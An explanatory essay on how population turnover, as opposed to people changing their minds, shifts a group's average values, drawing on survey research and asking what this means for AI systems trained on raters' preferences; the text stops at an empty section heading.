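# Population Turnover and Value Change: Should an AI System Follow the Values of a Changed Population?

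## How a population's values can change when no one changes their mind

Population turnover occurs when some people leave a population and others join it, through birth and death, migration, hiring and resignation, or any other route. It matters for AI because developers try to make AI systems follow the values of some group of people, and a group's membership changes. A group's average values can shift even if no member ever changes their views. An AI system that follows the average will behave differently after such a shift, and it is far from obvious that it should.

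Suppose 50 people in a population of 100 support some practice. Over the next 20 years, 40 people leave, 12 of them supporters, and 40 others arrive, 32 of them supporters. The 60 who stay keep their views.

| | People | Supporters at the start | Supporters 20 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayers | 60 | 38 | 38 |
| Leavers | 40 | 12 | – |
| Joiners | 40 | – | 32 |
| Whole population | 100 | 50 | 70 |

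Support has risen from 50 to 70 percent, though none of the 140 people involved has changed their mind.

Another population of 100 also starts with 50 supporters, but nobody leaves or joins, and 20 opponents become supporters. It too ends at 70 percent, so polls taken at the start and the end would give the same two results for both populations. The average moved in the second population through *conversion*, because the same people changed their minds, and in the first through *replacement*, because those who joined differed from those who left. Political scientists have long used these terms. *The New Deal Realignment in Real Time*, a study of American party identification that draws on Gallup polls from 1937 to 1952, examines how much of the shift came from each. Firebaugh (1992), in *Where does social change come from?*, complained that many discussions implicitly assume that public opinion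 changes because opinions change, and so overlook the possibility that it changes "because publics change".

### Splitting a change into its parts

For a population of constant size, a short identity separates the two:

change in the average = s × (stayers' later mean − stayers' earlier mean) + (1 − s) × (joiners' mean − leavers' mean)

Here s is the share of the population that stays. The starting average is s times the stayers' earlier mean plus (1 − s) times the leavers' mean. The later average is s times the stayers' later mean plus (1 − s) times the joiners' mean. Subtracting the starting average from the later one gives the identity above.

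If a supporter counts as 1 and an opponent as 0, a group's mean is the share that supports the practice. In the example, s is 0.6. The stayers' mean is 38/60 at both dates, so the first term is 0.6 × 0 = 0. The joiners' mean is 32/40, or 0.8, and the leavers' is 12/40, or 0.3, so the second term is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. Replacement therefore accounts for all 20 points. In the population where nobody left, s is 1, so the second term is 0 and conversion accounts for all 20 points.

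In most real populations, both terms are nonzero, and they can have opposite signs. Suppose that 6 of the 38 supporters who stayed had turned against the practice. The first term becomes 0.6 × (−0.10) = −0.06, and support ends at 64 percent. A newspaper would report a 14-point rise in support, even though everyone who changed their mind had turned against the practice.

*Evolutionary Decomposition and the Mechanisms of Cultural Change* (Beheim and Baldini, 2012) derives a more general version, which allows the population to grow or shrink and has separate terms for births, deaths, immigration and emigration. *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?* (Sobchuk and Beheim, 2025) uses a simpler form with terms for entrances, exits and individual change. When population size is constant, this simpler form reduces to the identity above, with the useful refinement that it compares joiners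 and leavers separately with the starting average. In the example, joiners contribute 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.5), or 12 points, because they were more supportive than the starting average, and leavers contribute 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.3), or 8 points, because they were less supportive.

The study examined the topics of English-language fiction between 1850 and 1940. War surged in novels around the First World War mainly because working authors switched to it from other subjects. Stories of the American wilderness, by contrast, rose when new writers, including Jack London, began to publish, and declined when those writers retired. Across 200 topics, the arrival of new authors accounted for 38.4 percent of the change on average, the departure of existing authors for 18.5 percent, and change within individual authors' work for 43 percent. These proportions describe topics in novels and do not carry over to moral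 values. Surveys are needed to measure the split for values, and the best-known claim about it is the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's theory that values shift largely as one generation succeeds another.

The identity does not by itself show what caused a change. Beheim and Baldini stress this about their own version, whose terms record correlations between people's traits and their entering or leaving the population. The joiners in the example contribute the same amount whether they got their views from parents, schools or an advertising campaign. The identity also misses some changes of mind. If a man opposes the practice at the first count, comes to support it, and dies before the second, he is recorded as an opponent who left. So with real records, a conversion term of zero means only that the people present at both counts showed no net change in their views.

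Most surveys question different people each time, so they cannot show who stayed in the population. Researchers therefore group respondents into cohorts by birth years and compare each cohort's average from one date to the next. Keskintürk (2026), in *Visualizing the Dynamics of Opinion Change*, divides the overall change into three terms: changes in cohort sizes, change within cohorts, and the interaction of the two. He notes that the method assumes a person's chance of leaving the population does not depend on their views, within a given cohort.

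The 100-person example violates that assumption. Suppose the original 100 people form one cohort and the 40 joiners form another. More opponents than supporters left the first cohort, so its average support rose from 50 to about 63 percent. The method therefore reports roughly 13 points of change within the cohort, 12 points from the changing mix of cohorts and −5 from the interaction. The total is correct, but it would be a mistake to read the 13 points as changed minds, because they come entirely from people leaving.

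### How an AI system comes to depend on a population

An *alignment target* is what an AI system's behaviour is meant to conform to, in this case the values of some population. The *constituency* is the population whose values ought to set that target. Developers cannot consult a whole constituency about every answer a system might give, so they consult a smaller group and let a model generalise from them.

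The most prominent method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes. A *rater*, someone whom the developer pays or asks to judge AI outputs, compares answers to the same request and picks the better one. The choices of many raters make up the *preference data*. A separate reward model learns from these data to predict which answers raters will favour, and the developer trains the AI system towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The raters' judgements continue to influence the system for as long as it is in use, even if the raters have all stopped rating. Other methods change the middle steps. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) recounts that some learn directly from the comparisons and others generate feedback from written principles. People still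 make the comparisons or write the principles.

Suppose the 100 people are raters comparing an answer that defends the practice with one that condemns it. A reward model trained on their preferences at the start would score the two answers equally. One trained on data from 20 years later would favour the defence by 70 to 30, and a system trained on the new data would shift the same way. The totals would be the same if 20 of the original raters had changed their minds instead. Only a developer who had tracked individual raters across both rounds could tell which had happened.

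Raters may not be reporting their own values at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that raters mostly judge whether an answer meets a standard such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and seldom report what they would want as users. For many requests this makes the rater's identity less important, because people who disagree about nearly everything else can agree on whether an answer followed the instructions. Identity matters much more when the standard is contested. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warn that if most raters are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a system trained on their judgements of harm will almost certainly do harm.

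### Two ways to read "the values of the people"

"The tenants of this building" can mean the people whose names were on the leases on the first of January, or whoever lives there. "The values of the people" is ambiguous in the same way. A target with a *fixed roster* follows the values of the particular people who belonged to the constituency at a stated date, while one with a *rolling roster* follows the values of whoever belongs to it at the time of use. A target with a fixed roster still changes when the people on the list change their minds.

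When values change only because people change their minds, the rolling roster of current members and the fixed roster of the original 100 people give the same result. In the population where 20 opponents changed their minds, both give 70 percent. In the population with turnover, the rolling roster gives 70 percent and the fixed roster gives 50 percent, because none of the original 100 people changed their minds while they were in the population.

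The 50 percent figure depends on the system continuing to count the people who left at their last known views. A developer might well find this awkward, particularly if those people are dead, and consult only the 60 people on the list who remain. Their support is 63 percent, so turnover would have moved the target by 13 points although nobody on the list had changed their mind. A fixed list prevents this only if the system keeps counting the people who have left. After a century or so, almost everyone on the list would be dead, and any rule for updating a target has to deal with this.

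### Why one person's changing values are a poor guide

Writers on AI have noticed that the values an AI system is meant to follow change over time. Großmann points to views on gender, sexuality and acceptable speech that were widespread decades ago and that many people would now reject. A good part of a population can be replaced over decades, and he does not distinguish people who changed their minds from people who joined the population later.

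When researchers do ask what a system should do about changed values, they usually consider a single person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that a person's preferences change through adaptation, drift, learning, reflection and deliberate choice. If the person has simply learned something, a system can aim for what they would want if better informed. The hard case is what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call genuine value change, in which the later preferences are no more informed or rational than the earlier ones. A system could serve whatever the person wants now, but this risks shifting or manipulating those wants. It could instead give weight to the person's past, present and future selves, but there is no settled way to choose the weights, and critics object that a person has a practical unity that a series of moments lacks.

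Little of this transfers to a changing membership. When one person's values change, she can look back and say whether she stands by the change or regrets it. Nobody in the 100-person example can do this, because no one went from opposing the practice to supporting it. Better information may not help either, because leavers and joiners can all be fully informed and still disagree. The worry about dividing up a unified person no longer applies, since a population is a collection of separate people. But the weights now belong to different people, so giving newcomers a larger share means giving someone else a smaller one.

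The same gap appears in the standard mathematics for combining many people's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set out a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, on which a system that meets certain conditions of rationality and respects unanimous preferences must maximise a weighted sum of individual utilities:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Each Uᵢ measures how good an outcome x is according to person i's preferences, and wᵢ is that person's weight. If 40 people with different preferences replace persons 61 to 100, U changes even though no individual's utility function has. The theorem takes the list of people from 1 to n as given, so it does not determine whether the system should keep the old list or adopt the new one.

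*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) comes closer to the problem. It contrasts earlier models of a single user's evolving preferences with its own population-level analysis, and it warns that systems strongly aligned to users' historical preferences will become increasingly misaligned as the environment changes. In the example of the 100 people, this warning assumes a rolling roster, because a system that stays at 50 percent is still correctly aligned with a fixed one.

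### Three verdicts on replacement

One possible view is that replacement is real change. On this view, a population's values are the values of its members. The members now support the practice by 70 to 30, so a system still aimed at an even split is out of date, just as it would be if 20 members had changed their minds. Social scientists often talk this way. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) lists cohort replacement among the ordinary ways norms change, alongside people's adjustment to what they believe others think. Someone who holds this view still has to explain why joining a group should be enough to change what the system aims at.

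The opposite view is that replacement is noise, because no argument won anyone over and the 20 points reflect only who was present at each count. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) raises a similar question about individuals whose moral preferences shift over time. It distinguishes "legitimate" changes, such as those that leave a person with well-formed preferences, from "illegitimate" ones that a system might ignore, and argues that telling them apart requires knowing how the change happened. Someone who applied this test to a population could say that replacement fails it, because nobody in the example reconsidered anything.

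"Noise" is ambiguous here, however. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in widely used preference data the same rater scored an identical exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 on separate occasions. That is noise in the ordinary sense, and it involves neither conversion nor replacement. The joiners' support for the practice is different, because they would give the same answer if asked again next week. So the second verdict needs a much stronger premise than messy data, namely that stable and sincere views should not change the target when new people bring them.

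The remaining verdict depends on whom the measured people represent. Suppose the 100 people are raters who stand in for a country of millions, where support has stayed at 50 percent throughout. The rise to 70 percent then reflects who quit and who was hired, and a system that followed it would move away from its constituency's values. This turnover among the people consulted is *sample turnover*. If the 100 people are themselves the constituency, the same figures describe *constituency turnover*, and the rise occurred among the people whose values are supposed to count. The distinction readily settles the raters' case but does not by itself settle the other, where a developer who knows that the constituency has turned over must still choose between a fixed roster and a rolling one.

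## How much value change comes from generations replacing one another

The choice between a fixed roster and a rolling one matters only to the extent that values change because new people replace old ones. For an AI system aimed at the values of a whole country, most turnover is generational, as old people die and young people grow up. Social scientists have argued for more than fifty years about how much of the change in public values this explains, and Inglehart's theory is the usual starting point.

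### Inglehart's theory and the surveys of 1970

The theory grew out of the French uprising of May 1968. In the elections that followed, workers swung towards General de Gaulle while the young middle class swung left. Inglehart proposed in *The Silent Revolution in Europe* (1971) that the two groups had different priorities because they had grown up with different amounts of security.

Inglehart (2008), in *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006*, bases his reasoning on two hypotheses. The scarcity hypothesis is that people give most attention to important needs they have not yet satisfied, so someone short of money or safety puts those first, and someone with plenty of both turns to other goals. The socialisation hypothesis is that people tend to keep the priorities they formed when young. Inglehart's example is a miser who grew up poor, saw hard work and thrift as the way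 out, and keeps hoarding long after he has enough. Inglehart claimed that change becomes much less likely once people have grown up, not that adults never change.

Together they imply a slow shift with a long delay. Europeans who grew up amid war and depression should care about order and prices for the rest of their lives, even after they become comfortable. Those who grew up in the boom after 1945 should care more about freedom and having a say. The first cohort to grow up secure reaches voting age fifteen or twenty years after prosperity begins, and from then on the national average moves each year as its members replace people who knew hardship.

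In February and March 1970, polling firms asked more than 10,000 people in Britain, West Germany, France, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands to pick the two most desirable of four goals: maintaining order in the nation, giving people more say in important political decisions, fighting rising prices, and protecting freedom of speech. Inglehart made respondents choose because nearly everyone favours all four. He later called those who picked order and prices *materialists* and those who picked free speech and more say *postmaterialists*, while everyone else counted as mixed.

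The gaps between young and old were very large:

| Percent of age group | Materialist, 16–24 | Materialist, 65 and over | Postmaterialist, 16–24 | Postmaterialist, 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 20 | 44 | 29 | 5 |
| Belgium | 19 | 45 | 26 | 2 |
| Italy | 18 | 54 | 28 | 4 |
| France | 21 | 50 | 20 | 2 |
| West Germany | 21 | 56 | 23 | 2 |
| Britain | 25 | 50 | 14 | 5 |

Britain was a useful test of the theory because it had been the richest of the six countries before the Second World War, but afterwards its economy grew about half as fast as the others. If values depend on security in youth, old Britons should have been more postmaterialist than old people in the other countries, and the gap between old and young should have been smallest in Britain. Both predictions held, although old Britons were only very slightly more postmaterialist than the old Dutch. Italy fitted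 the theory less well, because young Italians were more postmaterialist than their country's economic history suggested. Inglehart offered no explanation for this.

The age gap might instead exist because people become more materialist as they age. The sharpest break in the data came at about 25, when many people were marrying and starting families. If ageing explained the whole gap, the young people of 1970 would eventually adopt their elders' priorities and the national average would not change. Inglehart replied that class differences were too large for this explanation. A working-class Frenchman of 20 had roughly the priorities of a middle-class Frenchman in his fifties, which Inglehart thought ageing could explain only if the two classes had completely different life cycles. This reply is weaker than he made it sound, because the effects of ageing and class could add together. A single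 survey cannot separate ageing from generational change, and Inglehart himself said that a conclusive test would take several decades.

### What happened by 2006

By 2006 the surveys covered more than 35 years. Researchers score each cohort by subtracting the percentage of materialists from the percentage of postmaterialists. Inglehart found that cohorts' scores did not trend downwards over time, as they would have if people became more materialist with age. Most cohorts ended slightly more postmaterialist than they began. Across the six countries, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by four to one in the early 1970s, but by 2006 postmaterialists were slightly ahead.

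Generational replacement can change a population's average values only while the people entering it differ from those leaving, and in Western Europe that difference was shrinking. The four cohorts born after the war all scored about +5 on the index in 2006, and the two youngest were, if anything, a little less postmaterialist than the two before them. Inglehart blamed rising inequality, welfare cuts and youth unemployment. He expected the generational shift to end once the remaining pre-war cohorts had died, unless security began to rise again.

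*The Evidence for Generational Replacement* (2015), a review by Inglehart's frequent co-author Paul Abramson, quotes the political scientist Gabriel Almond, who called Inglehart's work "one of the few examples of successful prediction in political science". The praise is fair for the direction of change. But Inglehart also claimed that the change would come through generational replacement, and correctly predicting the direction is only weak evidence for that cause. Europeans grew richer over the same decades, and adults already alive in 1970 might have changed their values in response too.

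Abramson and Inglehart tried to measure the contribution of replacement directly. They built an imaginary population in which nobody dies and nobody new arrives. Each cohort keeps its 1970 size but takes on the scores of its real members in later surveys. Any change in this population must come from within the cohorts, so the difference between it and the real population shows the effect of replacement. From 1970 to 1984, the real population became more postmaterialist and the imaginary one did not. In *Generational Replacement and Value Change in Eight West European Societies* (1992), which used data up to 1990, they reported that replacement contributed to the growth of postmaterialism in West Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and Denmark, and was the major force behind it in France, Italy and Ireland.

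### Tormos's challenge

High inflation and economic crisis in the late 1970s and early 1980s could have kept adults from becoming more postmaterialist. Tormos (2012), in *Postmaterialist Values and Adult Political Learning*, therefore repeated the exercise for the six original countries with data up to 1999. This time postmaterialism rose even without population replacement, and Tormos estimated that change within cohorts produced 63 to 76 percent of the total increase. Tormos argued that such changes form a systematic trend because the economy itself had followed a trend, whereas Inglehart had treated them as short-term fluctuations that cancel out.

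These are the index scores for six of his cohorts in selected years:

| Year of birth | 1970 | 1981 | 1989 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1906–1915 | −44 | −53 | −30 | −26 |
| 1916–1925 | −31 | −46 | −21 | −38 |
| 1926–1935 | −28 | −42 | −14 | −31 |
| 1936–1945 | −19 | −35 | −7 | −13 |
| 1946–1954 | 4 | −27 | 3 | −12 |
| 1955–1964 | – | −19 | 8 | −8 |

Between 1981 and 1989 every one of these cohorts moved more than 20 points towards postmaterialism. Replacement cannot explain this, and it is hard to reconcile with a theory in which values barely move after youth. But most of the cohorts had lost much of that gain by 1999, and the people born between 1946 and 1954 were more materialist than in 1970. The order of the cohorts hardly changed throughout.

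Tormos's percentages are less reliable than his broader point. They come from straight lines that he fitted to each series, and the line for the real population climbs 26.8 points, while the index itself rose only about 15, from −27.6 to −12.3. Applying the imaginary population method directly to his cohort scores for 1970 and 1999 moves that population from about −28 to about −24, so change within cohorts accounts for about 4 of the 15 points, or roughly a quarter. With 1989 as the final year, the same calculation gives about half. To reach his highest estimate, 76 percent, he also removed each old cohort from the imaginary population once it fell below 10 percent of the sample. Removing these cohorts, which are the most materialist, raises the average even if nobody's values have changed.

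The answer depends heavily on which years are compared, and the dispute is over whether the rise of the 1980s was a lasting change or a recovery from a bad decade. The fall in the 1990s favours Inglehart. The swings may also not be changes in values at all. One of the four goals is fighting rising prices, and people choose it more often when inflation is high. Someone who chose it in 1981 but not in 1989 may have held the same values throughout and simply noticed that prices were no longer rising so fast. A developer who polled these countries in both years would still have recorded a large shift. Tormos himself mentions unrefuted work that denies that postmaterialism is a fundamental value.

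### Splitting a trend with repeated surveys

Few survey questions have anyone as devoted as Inglehart working on them, so researchers need a routine way to split a trend. Firebaugh's linear method is the standard one. It fits an equation to all the answers from all the years:

answer = a + b × (year of survey) + c × (year of birth)

The coefficient b measures how fast people born in the same year (a cohort) change their answers. Multiplying b by the number of years between the first and last surveys gives the change within cohorts. The coefficient c measures how much people's answers differ from those of people born a year earlier. Multiplying c by the rise in the population's average birth year gives the change between cohorts.

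Suppose support for a policy rises by 0.5 points a year within cohorts, and each later birth year adds 0.4 points. Over 20 years, the average adult's birth year might move forward by only 15 years, because people are living longer and the average adult is getting older. Change within cohorts is then 0.5 × 20, or 10 points, and change between cohorts is 0.4 × 15, or 6 points. The method assumes that both effects are linear and that every cohort changes at the same pace, so it would work poorly for the postmaterialism index, which rises and falls.

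The 10 points of change within cohorts may reflect turnover as well as conversion, so the 6 points attributed to replacement may not capture all the turnover. Selective departures can look like changed minds, as they did among the 100 people. Tormos points out that postmaterialists tend to have more education and higher incomes and so live longer, which makes an old cohort look more postmaterialist every year. Migration also changes who is in a cohort, since people who arrive at 40 join one whose earlier answers came from other people. Both are forms of turnover in the constituency, but this method counts them as change within a cohort. It also misses opposite changes of mind within a cohort, because they cancel out.

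Michael Hout (2021), in *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends*, studied change between and within cohorts on 283 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, between 1972 and 2018. On about 60 percent of the questions, recent cohorts were more liberal than earlier ones. On 48 percent, people within the same cohorts also became more liberal. A question can count toward both figures, and neither figure measures how far opinion moved. Still, the changes within cohorts suggest that generational replacement is not the only source of change in public opinion.

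### Following the same people

Panel surveys avoid the problem of changing membership by interviewing the same people repeatedly. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) uses General Social Survey panels that ran between 2006 and 2014. Members of each panel gave three interviews, about two years apart. The study covers 183 questions on subjects such as politics, race, free speech, gender roles and churchgoing.

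Kiley and Vaisey wanted to know whether changes in people's answers last. They could not have learned much by counting how many people gave a different answer the second time, because people misread questions, waver, or react to that week's news. Instead, they compared two models of how a person answers. In the *active updating* model, a person adjusts their previous answer, and the adjusted answer becomes the new starting point. In the *settled dispositions* model, a person has a fixed tendency, and their answers vary around it for temporary reasons.

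A third interview tells the models apart. Suppose a woman answers 4 on a five-point scale in the first interview and 2 in the second. If she has updated her view, the best guess for the third interview is 2. If she has a settled disposition, her first answer is as informative as her second, and the best guess is 3. Kiley and Vaisey estimated which guess does better across everyone in the panel:

expected third answer = α + φβ × (second answer) + (1 − φ)β × (first answer)

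A φ close to 1 means that the second answer carries nearly all the information, which suggests updating. A φ of 0.5 means that both earlier answers count equally, which suggests settled dispositions.

About 40 percent of the questions showed no sign of active updating, and most of the others showed only weak signs. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger adults, which is consistent with people settling as they age. It was also more common for public behaviour and high-profile issues than for private attitudes. Kiley and Vaisey think the results broadly support the view that culture changes through generational turnover.

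A year later, Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, repeated the comparison with a method that takes account of all three answers. The earlier method got almost no information from people who gave the same answer twice and then a different one, but the newer method can use their answers. It also treats the panels separately, which yields 536 combinations of question and panel. The settled model fitted better in 71 percent of them and the updating model in 16 percent, with the rest inconclusive. Among the questions included in all three panels, the settled model fitted better every time for 69. The updating model did so for only three, which were about reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home. The gun result is reassuring, because a gun stays in the house until someone gets rid of it.

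The length of the studies explains much of the apparent conflict between this and Hout's finding that cohorts became more liberal on nearly half of his questions. A cohort that drifts by half a point a year moves 2 points over a four-year panel, which is hard to distinguish from temporary wavering, but 23 points over Hout's 46 years. Vaisey and Kiley accept that some lasting change may be too rare to detect in samples of this size, and that neither of their methods can estimate what share of people changed. The panels are therefore good evidence that lasting conversion is uncommon over a few years, but much weaker evidence that it adds up to little over a lifetime.

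Panels also do not measure replacement, because they follow people who are already adults and leave out everyone who joins the population later. Researchers have to infer it by elimination, so if opinion on a question moved a long way and adults seldom changed their minds for good, new people must have moved it. On most questions, though, opinion did not move much. A model with no change in the population's average acceptably fitted 83 percent of Vaisey and Kiley's 536 combinations.

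### Where adults did change their minds

Attitudes to homosexuality are the main exception. Kiley and Vaisey found signs that individuals made lasting changes to their views on some questions about gay rights, and simple arithmetic also suggests this.

Generational replacement can change a population's values only as fast as its members turn over. In Tormos's European data, 52 percent of the 1999 sample belonged to cohorts too young for the 1970 survey, so a little under 2 percent of the adult population turned over each year. In Gallup's polls, American support for legal same-sex marriage rose from 27 percent in 1996 to 67 percent in 2018. If American adults turn over at about the same rate, some 40 percent of them were replaced in those 22 years. Replacement could have produced the whole 40-point rise only if every newcomer supported same-sex marriage and every person who died had opposed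 it. Both old and young people were divided on it, so many adults must have changed their minds.

Even with a roster limited to the Americans of 1996, an AI system would have had to change its position on same-sex marriage considerably, because many of the people on the roster changed their own views.

It is less clear why adults changed their views on same-sex marriage more than on most issues. Vaisey and Kiley suggest that lasting change in adults mostly follows major public events, and the long fight over same-sex marriage was public. But the same explanation would apply to many issues on which adults have not changed their views, so it does little to help predict which issue will be next.

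### When family size does the work

In Inglehart's account, newcomers differ from the people they replace because they grew up in different conditions. Newcomers can also differ because some kinds of parents have more children than others.

Suppose there are 100 couples, half of whom oppose abortion. The opponents have three children each, the others have two, and 70 percent of children share their parents' view. Of the 250 children, 135 oppose abortion, or 54 percent. If every couple had the same number of children, the figure would have stayed at 50 percent, so the 4-point increase comes entirely from family size. The children have learned nothing their parents did not know, and their generation had no formative experience of its own.

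In *Differential Fertility Makes Society More Conservative on Family Values* (2020), Tom Vogl and Jeremy Freese estimated the size of this effect in the United States by comparing the opinions Americans hold with those they would hold if conservatism on family matters had been unrelated to family size in the previous generation. In the example, the same comparison means counting each child of a three-child family as a third of a person and each child of a two-child family as a half, so that every family carries equal weight. Opposition then falls back to 50 percent. Vogl and Freese concluded that differences in family size had raised opposition to same-sex marriage and to abortion by 3 to 4 percentage points.

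This effect is small compared with a 40-point rise in support for same-sex marriage, and it works in the opposite direction. It shows that "replacement" covers very different processes. Cohorts can become more liberal because of how they grew up, while larger conservative families make each cohort less liberal than it would otherwise be. Surveys record only the net result. The effect could also matter more in future because, unlike Inglehart's mechanism, it does not depend on conditions continuing to improve. It requires only a lasting difference in family size and children who tend to resemble their parents.

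### How the balance differs between issues

No single percentage describes the split between replacement and conversion for values in general. The balance varies a good deal with the subject.

The evidence for replacement is strongest on questions about social trust, gender roles and civil liberties, where Vaisey and Kiley found that the settled model fit better in 91, 89 and 86 percent of cases respectively. If averages on these subjects move a long way over several decades, new people are probably responsible for most of the movement. The evidence is weaker for habits. The updating model fit better in half the cases for religious behaviour such as churchgoing, and in 41 percent for social behaviour such as going to bars, perhaps because other people notice and reinforce what one does. The priorities that Inglehart studied shift steadily through replacement, but they also swing with the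 economy in every cohort. Much of the change in views on gay rights came from people changing their minds.

Change in racial attitudes probably falls somewhere in between. In 1972 more than 40 percent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage, as Kiley and Vaisey recall, and three decades later so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. About half the adult population is replaced in that time. Replacement could account for the whole decline only if nearly every supporter had been in the half that died, which is hard to believe, but it could easily account for most of it.

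The length of the period matters as much as the subject. Over four years only about 7 percent of adults turn over, so replacement seldom moves an average far. Replacement can still exceed *net* conversion when people who change their minds in opposite directions cancel one another out. David Butler and Donald Stokes, whose study of British voters Inglehart cites, concluded that replacement contributed more than conversion to the swing from Conservative to Labour between 1959 and 1963. Over a century, hardly anyone is present at both ends, so anyone comparing the two dates must attribute nearly all the change to replacement, even if every generation changed its mind in middle age.

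## When the raters and users of an AI system turn over

In the European surveys, a little under 2 percent of the adult population turned over each year. The people whose judgements train an AI system can turn over far faster, because a developer who switches contractors could replace every rater within weeks.

Raters are rarely a fixed group. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes preference data as the work of paid annotators, often crowdworkers or contractors, whose managers control selection, training, qualification tests and pay. Changing any of these can change who does the rating. Higher pay attracts people with better job options, a stricter test excludes people who would have passed the old one, and a contractor in another country brings in people who grew up under different laws and customs. Some raters also quit.

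Changing the recruiting platform can change who the raters are, even when the eligibility rules stay the same. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same survey on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. Both samples were limited to American adults with an approval rate above 98 percent for past work, but the Mechanical Turk participants were younger. A developer who moved rating work from Prolific to Mechanical Turk might therefore get younger raters without asking for them.

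Such changes are hard to detect afterwards. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the preference datasets available to researchers often have timestamps but do not reliably identify the rater.

### A shift that comes from recruitment

Suppose younger people approve of a certain answer 70 percent of the time and older people 40 percent. Over a few years, the constituency goes from 50 to 52 percent young. Meanwhile, the developer changes contractors, and the rater pool goes from 40 to 60 percent young. No one changes their mind.

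| | Percent young, before | Percent young, after | Approval before | Approval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constituency | 50 | 52 | 55 | 55.6 |
| Rater pool | 40 | 60 | 52 | 58 |

The two groups' approval rates differ by 30 points, so average approval rises by 0.3 points for each percentage point added to young people's share. That share rose by 2 points in the constituency and 20 points in the rater pool, so approval rose by 0.6 points in the constituency and 6 points in the pool. A developer who looked only at the ratings would think approval had risen ten times as much as it did in the constituency. If the pool's age mix had changed only as much as the constituency's, measured approval would have risen by 0.6 points, so the other 5.4 points come from recruitment.

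The second round of ratings is nevertheless slightly more accurate than the first, since it overstates approval by 2.4 points and the first understated it by 3. New raters can make a pool more representative, so turnover alone is no reason to go back to the old figure. But a developer would be wrong to treat the difference between the rounds as a change in the constituency. A developer who knows the raters' ages can reweight their answers to match the constituency, which gives 55 and 55.6 for the two rounds, as long as young raters think like other young people.

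Turnover in the sample is therefore not evidence that the target has moved, unless the people consulted are the constituency. Suppose a company builds an assistant for its own staff and every employee rates its answers. If the share of young employees rises from 40 to 60 percent, approval among the people the assistant is meant to follow rises from 52 to 58 percent. Reweighting the ratings to the earlier age mix would remove a real change in the constituency's average.

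Keeping the same raters for years does not avoid the problem. If the original pool had stayed on, measured approval would have remained at 52 percent and the developer would have missed the 0.6-point rise. That hardly matters over a few years. But about half of a country's adults are replaced over three decades, so the pool could fall far behind the country, and the developer would have adopted a fixed roster without meaning to.

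### When the same raters give different answers

Ratings can also change when the raters stay the same. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Vijay Keswani and colleagues asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 choices, and six cases appeared twice in every session so the researchers could check whether a person answered them the same way each time.

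Of the 1,410 people who began, 404 completed at least three sessions with valid answers and 132 completed all five. These 404 people changed their answer to a repeated case about 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the case. They changed their answers least often when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and more often when the facts were more evenly split.

Turnover cannot explain these changes, because Keswani and colleagues compared each person's answers with that same person's other answers. Answers can therefore change even when the raters stay the same. But the study cannot show anything about generational change, since five sessions took only about eight days on average. Keswani and colleagues name the short period as a limitation and expect larger changes over longer periods.

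Many participants came to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have been tired or have worked out what mattered to them, and a record of their choices is not enough to tell which. Only a small part of the original group stayed until the fifth session, so comparing all the answers from the first session with all those from the fifth would mix changes in people's answers with changes in who was answering.

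But random inconsistency does not usually create a trend. Suppose each rater in the age example gives the opposite of their usual answer 15 percent of the time. Measured approval among young raters falls from 70 to 64 percent, because more approvals than disapprovals get reversed, and among older raters it rises from 40 to 43 percent. The pool's measured approval then rises from 51.4 to 55.6 percent, which is 4.2 points instead of 6. The inconsistency makes the shift caused by recruitment look smaller, and by itself it would produce no shift unless raters became more or less careless between rounds.

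People are also often inconsistent when they rate AI answers. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers in which one rater scored the same greeting at 10, 50 and 100. They found 683 cases in which one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of these, or about 20 percent, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

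In 44 of the inconsistent cases, the request, the answer and the AI model were the same. Ghafouri and colleagues concluded that in 25 of them the rater had no real preference, and in 14 had made one up on the spot. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like mistakes in doing the task, and only one seemed to reflect a genuine preference that had not yet settled. The researchers looked only at cases where the scores conflicted, so these proportions don't apply to ratings in general.

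Dropping inconsistent raters, the obvious remedy, is itself a form of sample turnover. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people score how harmful a request is, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest. Removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of the requests. A developer who introduced a consistency test only to clean the data could therefore end up with a stricter system. Reweighting by age or politics would probably not undo this, because demographic and ideological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency.

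Averaging over many raters cancels out only errors that lie in different directions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful working conditions could bias a whole workforce's judgements in the same direction, for example when people move between labelling disturbing material and comparing chatbot answers. So far this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. If it is right, a new contractor that employs the same kinds of people but gives them a heavier workload could produce different preference data.

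### Harsher votes on Chatbot Arena

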